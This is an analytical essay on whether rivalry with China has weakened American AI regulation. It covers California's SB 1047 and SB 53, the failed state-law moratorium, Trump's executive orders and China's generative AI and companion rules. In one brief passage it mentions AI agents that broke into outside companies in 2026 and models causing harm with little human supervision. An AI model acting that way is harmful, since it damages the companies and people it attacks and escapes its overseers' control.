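The best-known estimate of what American AI rules cost comes from CCIA, a technology trade group. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. CCIA's members would benefit from preemption, and the estimate depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI and how much more productive it would make them.

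Almost all of the $600 billion total depends on those assumptions, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as he assumes, and revenue fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion. If state laws don't slow adoption at all, the total would be about $39 billion.

Even if the figure is right, it measures government revenue and can't be converted into months of lead. A state law on AI in hiring could make employers slower to buy software without delaying the training of any frontier model. Slower adoption could still hurt the United States in its contest with China in two ways. Developers would have less money from customers to spend on the next model. And if the contest is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, as China's AI+ Initiative suggests, slow adoption would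 itself put the United States behind. On that view, rules on AI users are a greater concern than safety testing at a few laboratories.

### Whether a slower leader means a slower follower

If a law delayed American developers by two months, Chinese developers might lose time too, either because Beijing chose to slow them down or because they had less American work to build on.

Opinions differ on whether China would slow down if the United States did. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the common belief that China would keep going and win "complete BS." The Chinese commentators whom Qi quotes were suspicious when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said American companies were trying to stop competitors from closing the gap, and predicted that none of them would really slow down. Amodei told CBS News that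 the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China didn't slow down as well. It seems safer not to count on China to slow down voluntarily.

Even if Beijing didn't hold anyone back, a delayed American release would also delay anyone who distils the model by training on its outputs. Chinese developers also learn from American ones which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek had introduced the training method R1 used, so it wasn't simply copying, but OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. Abiri quotes two researchers who argue that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it.

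The history of the gap gives this idea some support. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Chinese developers working in isolation could easily have fallen much further behind, yet leading open models, many of them Chinese, were on average only 8 points behind in early 2026. The gap could have stayed this small because Chinese developers learn from American ones. It could also have stayed small because both countries have the same published research and similar engineers, in which case an American delay would have less effect on China.

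The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well at commercial coding but badly at the hardest kinds of hacking. American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, so those models' answers would give a developer few good examples of hacking to train on. Moonshot AI, which makes K3, may also care more about serving paying customers than about training its model to hack browsers.

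Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers would keep improving whatever American developers did. AI gets cheaper to build over time. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, according to figures Abiri cites. Chinese developers have also become good at working with limited hardware. DeepSeek built its early 2025 models with weaker chips that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. A Chinese laboratory with plenty of its own ideas could therefore close the gap by nearly two months during a two-month American delay.

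Policies to protect the lead can make China less dependent on American work. Amodei wants the government to crack down on distillation. If that succeeded, Chinese developers would probably fall further behind at first. But a Chinese company that no longer relied on American models would slow down less when American developers did, so each month of American delay would shrink the lead by more.

### The delay at which the race argument holds

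These quantities fit into a short formula. Let the carry-over be the delay to Chinese developers as a share of the delay to American ones. Then

new lead = old lead − delay × (1 − carry-over).

Suppose American developers have a six-month lead and domestic rules delay them by two months. If none of that delay carries over to Chinese developers, the lead shrinks to four months. If half of it carries over, the lead shrinks to five, and if all of it does, the lead stays at six. The table starts from a six-month lead and includes the two long licensing delays.

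| Delay to American developers | Lead with no carry-over | Lead if half the delay carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 5.5 months | 5.75 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 6 months (ERNIE Bot) | None | 3 months |
| 9.9 months (FDA median) | China leads by 3.9 months | About 1 month |

Nobody has measured the carry-over, and half is only an illustration. The carry-over may also take time to appear. Chinese developers who were still learning from last year's American models wouldn't be affected by the delay immediately, so the lead might fall to four months before recovering to five.

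A rule could do serious damage without eliminating the lead. Suppose that the United States needs a lead of at least three months for it to be useful. With a six-month lead, it could absorb a three-month delay if China were unaffected, or a six-month delay if half of the delay carried over to China. With a four-month lead, those limits would fall to one month and two months. Officials who believe that the lead is at the low end of the estimates and that China would be unaffected therefore have a real case against any rule that delays each release by more than a few weeks.

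That case applies to slow licensing, moratoriums and perhaps very harsh liability, but not to the disclosure duties in most of the bills that the same officials have opposed. A duty that delays American developers by four days a year would take more than seven years to use up a spare month of lead, even if it didn't slow Chinese developers at all. Supporters of the race argument can reply that modest rules lead to stricter ones. That may happen, but they need separate evidence that it will, and Congress could write a limit on delays into the law.

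### What a six-month lead is worth

At the current pace, six months of progress adds about 7 points on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than the 8-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Customers would notice that difference, but many would accept older performance for a lower price, so the American lead doesn't guarantee American companies the market. AISI estimated that a simulated attack costing about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

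The military value of the lead is harder to judge. Armed forces usually take years to buy a new system and train people to use it, so a six-month lead in the laboratory may make little difference on a battlefield. Software for hacking or intelligence work could be in use much sooner. The lead would matter most if AI systems began to do most of the research on their successors. If progress on the index doubled to 28 points a year, a six-month lead would equal 14 points, and the leader could use its better systems to extend the lead. Bessent's fear of a permanent loss makes most sense in that situation, and a two-month delay would then matter far more than it does now.

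AISI describes a more modest use for the lead. It gives companies and governments that can use the best closed models some time to fix their own security weaknesses before similar hacking ability appears in open models, which anyone can run without safeguards. Some rules would give them more time. Suppose an American developer finishes and releases a model in January, and a Chinese open model matches it in July. Defenders have six months. Now suppose a law postpones the public release until March but lets defenders start using the model in January, and the delay also sets the Chinese developers back a month, to August. Defenders then have seven months, even though the gap between the two public releases has shrunk to five.

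## Has rivalry weakened American AI rules? The record from 2024 to 2026

Most of the AI bills that American officials have fought would have had little effect on the country's lead over China. Fear of losing that lead could still have stopped or weakened the bills, since politicians act on what they believe. Decisions that California, Congress and the White House made between 2024 and 2026 help show whether it did.

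### Three routes from rivalry to lighter rules

Rivalry could weaken AI regulation by convincing lawmakers that strict rules would let China win, leading them to vote against such rules. If so, the politicians who worry most about China should also be the most opposed to AI rules, and opposition should strengthen after a shock such as the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

Rivalry with China could also weaken AI rules through lobbying. A company that wants light rules for commercial reasons can argue that strict ones would help China, which appeals to people who don't care about its profits. If this happens, campaigns against almost any costly rule should mention China, and many do. But rivalry weakens the rules this way only if the China argument wins votes that complaints about cost and red tape wouldn't have won.

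Finally, rivalry could change who makes AI rules. Presidents have wide powers over national security, so treating AI as part of a contest with China moves decisions from the states and Congress to the White House. That should produce executive orders, lawsuits and private deals where legislators might have passed statutes. The rules wouldn't necessarily be light, because a president who feared AI could use the same powers to restrain developers.

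### How the United States regulated the early internet

The United States regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s, when it had no serious rival to fear. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and few people in China were online. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A year later the Clinton administration adopted the principle that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on it. In 1998 Congress stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, a small precedent for the 2025 attempt to stop them from regulating AI.

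Security worries also affected computing in that decade, but mainly through export restrictions. In a letter opposing a California AI bill, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) recalled that the government had banned sales of "supercomputers" to certain countries, under limits that would now cover a smartphone.

So American AI rules could easily be light even without rivalry with China. But the 1990s don't rule out an effect from rivalry. Americans have since had two decades of experience with social media, and one might expect them to want stricter rules for AI than they had for the early web. If the rules turn out no stricter, something may be keeping them light, and rivalry is one candidate. Even in the 1990s there were exceptions, such as the children's online privacy law Congress passed in 1998, and children have been a recurring exception in the AI debate as well.

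### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of those models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time.

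The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) is concerned with "critical harms". These include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage. They also include harm on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision. A developer would have had duties at each stage:

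- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
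- From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the state attorney general an annual statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Developers wouldn't have needed an official's approval before releasing a model, so this wasn't a licensing system. They would have judged the risk themselves and might have had to defend that judgement in court. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the attorney general could have sought damages and court orders, as well as civil penalties in limited circumstances such as actual harm.

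The legislature softened the bill before passing it. Legislators removed criminal penalties for perjury, dropped a proposed oversight agency, narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Kohler reports that Anthropic proposed some of the changes and then gave the bill measured support. Anthropic was at least as worried about China as the developers who opposed the bill, so concern about China didn't determine a developer's position on SB 1047.

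Supporters also made a national security case for the bill. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, his office warned that recklessly developed models could endanger national security. When OpenAI raised its own security concerns, Wiener pointed to endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes (Payment Expert (2024)). The bill might also have helped directly against China, because its cybersecurity duty covered "advanced persistent threats", the usual term for well-resourced hackers, many of whom work for governments.

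### The arguments against SB 1047

Besides the general complaint about cost, opponents made four main arguments: that the bill would help foreign rivals, discourage developers from publishing open models, burden start-ups, and interfere in a federal matter. Five documents from August 2024 show how much weight different opponents gave to each argument: letters from OpenAI (2024), Andreessen Horowitz, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and Representative Zoe Lofgren (published by House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), and the California Chamber of Commerce's flyer for legislators, *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (2024).

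| Opponent | Foreign rivals | Open models | Start-ups and small firms | Federal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Names China once | Brief | Brief | Main argument |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Chinese companies are catching up, and developers may leave for China | Yes | Main argument | Yes, on constitutional grounds |
| California Chamber of Commerce | "Other countries" may dominate AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
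| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lofgren | Not mentioned, apart from a line on American competitiveness | Yes | Yes | Only after the veto |

None of the five documents relied mainly on arguments about China, though five is a small sample. OpenAI mainly argued that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with weapons risks and that states would compete with them for scarce talent. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, mostly objected that AI safety science was immature. She wrote that the bill relied on standards and tests that did not yet exist, and that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes while discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm.

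The investor Vinod Khosla made China his main argument in Khosla Ventures' *How a California bill could have national implications in US’ tech race*, writing that more advanced AI in Chinese hands was a much larger risk than "the small probabilities of sentient AI". But he also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on safety, as a well-considered balance. His race argument was therefore compatible with some federal rules.

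China was more prominent in the campaign aimed at the public. On the website where it accused the bill of helping China, Andreessen Horowitz also gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm's letter to Wiener mentioned China but was mostly about training costs, perjury, liability and a shutdown requirement. One would expect this difference if lobbyists thought the China argument would persuade voters more than the bill's author.

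### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention China or any other foreign rival. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by where people used them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He warned about curtailing innovation and wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

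Newsom rejected the argument that only the federal government should regulate AI's national security implications. He said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act. Of the opponents' arguments, the closest to his own was the California Chamber of Commerce's technical objection that the bill equated a model's size with its risk and would miss harms from cheaper models.

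His stated reasons may not have been his real ones. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side using anonymous sources, dismisses them, saying nobody on either side wanted the bill to cover small models. It suggests that Newsom was returning favours to wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. The blog admits it doesn't fully understand why Conway opposed SB 1047. Rivalry could have influenced the veto indirectly if Conway was worried about China, but there is no evidence that he was.

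The China argument probably had little to do with Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Legislators had heard it throughout August and still passed the bill, 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. The campaign against the bill may have lost it some votes, since an earlier version had passed the Senate 32 to 1, but China was only one part of that campaign. Newsom also had no obvious reason to hide a concern about China if he had one. Citing China would have sounded more public-spirited than returning a favour, and the bill's opponents would have welcomed it.

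### SB 53, a year later

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier AI bill by Wiener. Rivalry with China had not eased. DeepSeek had released R1, and the White House had published an Action Plan that described AI as a race for global dominance. If rivalry had been the main obstacle, SB 53 should have been harder to sign than SB 1047.

The new law was much lighter, though:

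| Duty on the largest developers | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

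After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 put their recommendations into law, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Encode AI (2025), a youth-led group that co-sponsored both bills, described the approach as "trust-but-verify". This sequence fits both Newsom's 2024 statement that he wanted evidence first and the explanation based on donors, since they had less to fear from a disclosure law.

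The contrast rules out the simplest version of the causal claim, that a state can't pass frontier AI rules while the country competes with China. Rivalry might still limit how strict the rules can be, so that disclosure requirements pass but liability or audits don't. But opponents of SB 1047 had many objections to liability that would apply even if China had no AI industry. For example, Andreessen Horowitz complained that start-ups would have to hire expensive lawyers and that software developers had never before had to certify their products' risks under penalty of perjury.

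### The moratorium on state laws

In 2025 supporters of the race argument tried to persuade Congress to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed the moratorium in May as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, did much to defeat it. She had negotiated exceptions with Ted Cruz, then decided that the final wording did too little to protect "kids, creators and conservatives". IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* attributes the change partly to a letter from 130 organisations about that wording. Blackburn is a harsh critic of the Chinese government, but she evidently didn't think that competing with China required giving up state laws on child safety or musicians' voices.

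Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is a clearer counterexample to the belief route. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut off American cooperation with China on AI. In September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required developers to put advanced systems through federal testing before deploying them. Two senators can't establish a pattern, but they show that a member of Congress can be among the most hawkish on China and still be among the keenest on AI rules.

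The 99 to 1 vote makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that November. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said that nothing had changed since the July vote except that more people had been scammed and more children had died (*Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition*, 2025). Supporters cited China again, but they also had the CCIA's $600 billion estimate, which doesn't depend on China. Congress left preemption out of that year's defence bill.

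These defeats show that the China argument couldn't get Congress to override the states. They are much weaker evidence about whether it helped stop Congress from passing its own rules, because blocking a federal bill is far easier than passing one. Overriding the states takes majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature, while a committee chairman who believes the China argument can block a federal testing law by never holding a vote. The argument could therefore do a lot to keep federal rules weak even if every public attempt at preemption failed.

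### The White House takes over

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A photograph in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) shows Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks beside him at the signing. Trump justified the order by saying that the United States was racing adversaries for supremacy in AI and that its companies had to be free from cumbersome regulation to win. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

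Trump still needed Congress to preempt state laws, and on 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national law. The law firm Proskauer notes that it covered child safety, copyright, liability and preemption, and followed the same lines as the December order. Two days earlier, Blackburn had released her own draft bill. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* says both documents were meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws and to protect children, but differed on liability and preemption. Blackburn's draft would also have required the government to evaluate frontier models once they reached certain capabilities. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* called the draft unlikely to advance in that form, but said the idea of evaluations had support in both parties.

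Colorado looks like the order's biggest success. Its 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to prevent discrimination, for example in hiring. In May 2026, while the Justice Department and xAI were suing, the state replaced it with a lighter law based on notices. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, and the legislature had postponed it in August 2025, four months before Trump's order. Federal pressure may have decided a debate that the law's critics were already winning. The new law still has some force. When the state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026, Proskauer warned companies that had ignored most state AI laws that this one should feel different.

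In Utah, where Republicans control the government, the White House objected to HB 286 and the bill never became law. Other states did pass frontier AI laws. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois adopted SB 315. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly asked AI companies to agree to slow down until safety research caught up, and to let independent experts verify the slowdown (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

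Federal pressure therefore seems to have worked where state leaders had their own doubts or belonged to the president's party. All of these states faced the same competition from China, so rivalry can't explain why they reacted differently. It could still explain why the White House pressured them.

### Trump's postponed order

Trump's decisions offer better evidence that fear of China has weakened American oversight. On 21 May 2026 he postponed signing an executive order that would have set up a classified process for measuring what advanced AI systems can do. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he was unwilling to risk that lead, according to Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

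Unlike Newsom, Trump cited China as his reason when he made the decision. But the same article cites a Politico report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology leaders had already objected to the order. Trump may have sincerely believed that testing would make the country lose its lead, or he may have given in to powerful supporters and found a patriotic explanation. Both could be true if the technology leaders persuaded him by talking about China, as critics say the industry does when it lobbies against regulation.

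The administration has also used its security powers against an American developer. It placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the end of June 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the end of a standoff. Export controls aren't domestic AI rules as defined here, but a government that wanted only to remove obstacles for American companies would probably not have imposed them. When security officials gain power over AI, they can restrict it as well as deregulate it, without a vote in Congress.

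### Talks with China and a voluntary accord

The rivalry eased slightly in September 2026. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on what it called superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House's next move on AI was a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

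If fear of China were the main reason Trump didn't regulate AI, an agreement with China should have made him more willing to regulate. He signed something that looked like regulation but imposed no binding duties, and promised on the same day never to "stifle" AI. This counts a little against the belief route. But four days is far too short for a test, and the two governments had agreed only to talk, so Trump could reasonably have thought that China was as dangerous as it had been the week before.

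Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the accord, and all had opposed SB 1047, which would have made them hire outside auditors. They also had other objections to the bill, including the liability it created. But if outside audits were enough to let China win, they would be dangerous whether the companies accepted them by law or by choice. The companies seem to have objected mainly to legal obligations. OpenAI had already gone further by calling for mandatory national rules on 9 September.

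### Voters and the November 2026 elections

Voters appear to have wanted stricter AI rules. Opponents of SB 1047 published a poll with heavily slanted wording, and supporters then worked with some opponents to write a fair question. Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support from both parties and from technology workers, according to Astral Codex Ten. One poll in one state can't represent the country, and few respondents would have known much about the bill. But the result suggests that the campaign about China hadn't persuaded most Californians.

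By November 2026 AI had become an important national issue. But the NBC exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so some voters who said these weighed heavily on their choice were probably thinking about electricity bills or a building site near their home. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships, giving them 30, their first majority since 2011, and took full control of six more states.

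Lau and colleagues describe how this changed the debate in Congress. Lori Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would replace the bar on state laws with a floor. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and she was considering going ahead without him. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reports, legal liability and government power to halt the most dangerous models.

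None of this had become law by December. Trump is still president and can veto bills. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. They would need four Republican senators just to get a contested bill past a filibuster. States with new Democratic governments may well act sooner than Congress.

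### Why pressure for rules grew while the rivalry continued

Demand for AI rules rose sharply between 2024 and 2026 while competition with China stayed intense, so something else must have caused the rise. The most likely causes are the AI agents that broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026, the spread of data centres, and stories about children harmed by chatbots.

This doesn't prove that rivalry had no effect, because rivalry may have delayed rules that are now on their way. To measure the delay, one would need a period when the rivalry was much weaker but people were about as worried about AI, and there hasn't been one. The 1990s don't qualify because, although the United States had no such rival then, people didn't have the same worries about AI.

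The rise in pressure shows that accepting the race argument does not end the debate. The members of the new House caucus want the United States to lead in AI, and so does Trahan's Republican co-author. Many politicians now believe both that the country should stay ahead of China and that developers should have binding duties, and they see no contradiction.

### How well each route holds up

The record makes the belief route a less plausible explanation of what legislatures did. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite opponents' warnings about foreign competition, and it passed SB 53 after the shock of R1. The Senate removed the moratorium, and hawkish senators proposed strict rules. The route is more plausible for Trump, who gave the American lead as his reason for postponing an order in May 2026 and for his reluctance to add guardrails in September. If he was sincere, rivalry has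 weakened federal oversight where one person's belief makes the most difference. In Congress, the belief may also have helped to stop bills before they came to a vote, but that effect would leave almost no trace.

The evidence for the lobbying route is incomplete. Companies and investors used the China argument against SB 1047 and for the moratorium, and they had access to key politicians. They won the House vote on the moratorium but lost in the Senate and in California's legislature. California's governor gave them their biggest win by vetoing SB 1047, but he rejected or ignored their security arguments. Nobody has shown that any outcome would have been different if they had relied only on money, personal ties and complaints about red tape.

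The authority route has the most support. After Congress refused to preempt state laws, decisions moved to the White House, which issued an order citing a race with adversaries, sued a state, imposed and lifted controls on Anthropic's models, and negotiated a private accord. The effect on how strict the rules are is mixed, because Colorado retreated while New York and Illinois pressed on. Rivalry also may not have been necessary. Trump has fought California over car emissions and immigration, where China wasn't the issue, and he might have attacked its AI laws even without a foreign rival to cite.

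## What China and Europe show about rivalry and regulation

China is on the other side of the same rivalry, so if rivalry by itself weakened AI rules, Chinese rules should have weakened too. Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 Xi urged them to master advanced chips and foundational software. The European Union offers a different comparison, because it also worries about falling behind in AI but isn't competing with the United States or China for military supremacy.

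### What China dropped from its 2023 rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the draft, every provider would have had to apply for a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures in July. These limit the duty to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) explains. Several other duties changed as well:

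| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Every public service | Only services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve its accuracy |
| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | Providers must stop the output, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
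| Users' real names | Required | No specific requirement |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | None specified |
| Political content | Strict limits | Strict limits |

Sun and Zeng's article-by-article comparison, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, shows more substantive easings than the two Abiri counts, which are the end of blanket licensing and the softer accuracy clause. The loss of the fines matters less than it seems. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), regulators can still punish providers under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and can suspend a service in serious cases.

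The final version kept the political controls. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their models from inciting subversion or separatism. Those whose services could shape opinion must also file their algorithms with the authorities. A chatbot open to everyone can shape opinion, so ending blanket licensing probably helped specialised services more than the best-known chatbots. The final version also added a power to block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

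Sun and Zeng attribute many of the changes to feedback from legal experts and from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Some of the agencies that joined the CAC were also responsible for promoting the industry. Ordinary lobbying and bureaucratic bargaining could therefore explain the softer text, even if rivalry with the United States played no part. But the companies may have won changes by citing American competition, as American companies cite competition from China. This is hard for outsiders to check because, as Abiri notes, Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque and scholars have to infer motives from speeches and successive drafts.

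The one hint of rivalry in the text is a new article that encourages "independent innovation" in algorithms, chips and software. This makes sense for China, because the United States is trying to cut off its access to advanced chips.

### Leniency as a competitive strategy

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang makes the fullest argument that competition softened China's rules. She argues that Chinese laws matter partly as signals. Officials and judges have wide discretion and look to Beijing for guidance, so when Beijing visibly softens a law, they take it as a sign to go easy on AI companies. Investors also see that the government wants the industry to grow.

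Zhang finds that Chinese officials and judges were lenient. By January 2024, regulators had licensed more than 40 language models and related applications. Lawyers told her that many companies now only had to register their assessments with a local office. In November 2023 a Beijing court granted copyright in an image made with AI, and the presiding judge said that this would encourage people to use the technology. Zhang concludes that leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European companies, which face heavier regulation, and American ones, which face more lawsuits. She also warns that it could lead to accidents.

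She says that American chip controls intensified the rivalry between the United States and China and so further reduced Beijing's incentive to regulate strictly. But the United States had already imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, six months before the CAC published its strict draft. The controls didn't stop the CAC from proposing tough rules, though they may have helped other agencies to weaken the draft.

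Zhang gives other reasons for leniency. The Chinese economy slumped in 2023, and the state invests in AI companies, buys from them and supplies them with data. In September 2023 the CAC proposed looser rules on sending data abroad after businesses complained. Legislators had also removed most of the data protection clauses from an e-commerce bill after technology companies lobbied them. Beijing evidently softens draft rules when growth is at stake, including in fields where nobody is talking about an AI race.

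China has also been willing to hurt its own technology companies while competing with the United States. In November 2020, after two years of trade war, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company. The wider crackdown lasted until 2022 and scared off investors. This suggests that rivalry doesn't always make governments protect their national champions. However, Abiri cites an earlier article in which Zhang argued that the crackdown pushed large companies away from consumer platforms and towards core technologies such as AI. On that reading, Beijing was strict with its companies because it wanted to compete.

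### Where China became stricter

China has added binding rules since Zhang wrote in early 2024. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and with hidden marks in the file's data (*Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content*, translated by Sabio, 2025). Enforcement intensified in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The CAC sanctioned apps including the video editor Jianying for labelling violations (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026).

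China's rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. A University of Cologne blog describes them as the first national regulations devoted to human-like AI services. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours, intervene when someone is in severe distress, and avoid encouraging dependency. They can't offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*.

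The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, for serious harm to users, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*. That is little money for a large technology company, but regulators can also shut a service down. ByteDance and Alibaba responded to the rules before they took effect, announcing that they would close the custom AI agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps, according to Swissinfo's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA que imitan personalidad*.

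Some of this strictness comes from fear of losing political control, which Zhang considers the main reason China began regulating AI so early. In 2018, for example, the authorities had the news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores because of what its algorithms were recommending. Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, shows that the list of banned content in the companion rules starts with threats to national security and attempts to overturn the socialist system, and includes self-harm only later. But political control doesn't explain the two-hour reminders or the ban on virtual partners for minors. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. American politicians have similar worries about children and chatbots.

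The companion rules exempt work assistants, education and scientific research unless these involve sustained emotional interaction. The exemptions could be an effect of rivalry, because they protect many of the uses that matter most in economic competition. They also follow from the purpose of the rules, since few people become emotionally dependent on a work assistant.

China's filing system for generative AI, which helps the government control what chatbots say about politics, also seems compatible with rapid growth. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national procedure, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications built on filed models had registered with local offices. These totals don't show how many services the authorities rejected or how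 long the successful ones waited, but the procedure doesn't seem to be keeping most companies out of the market.

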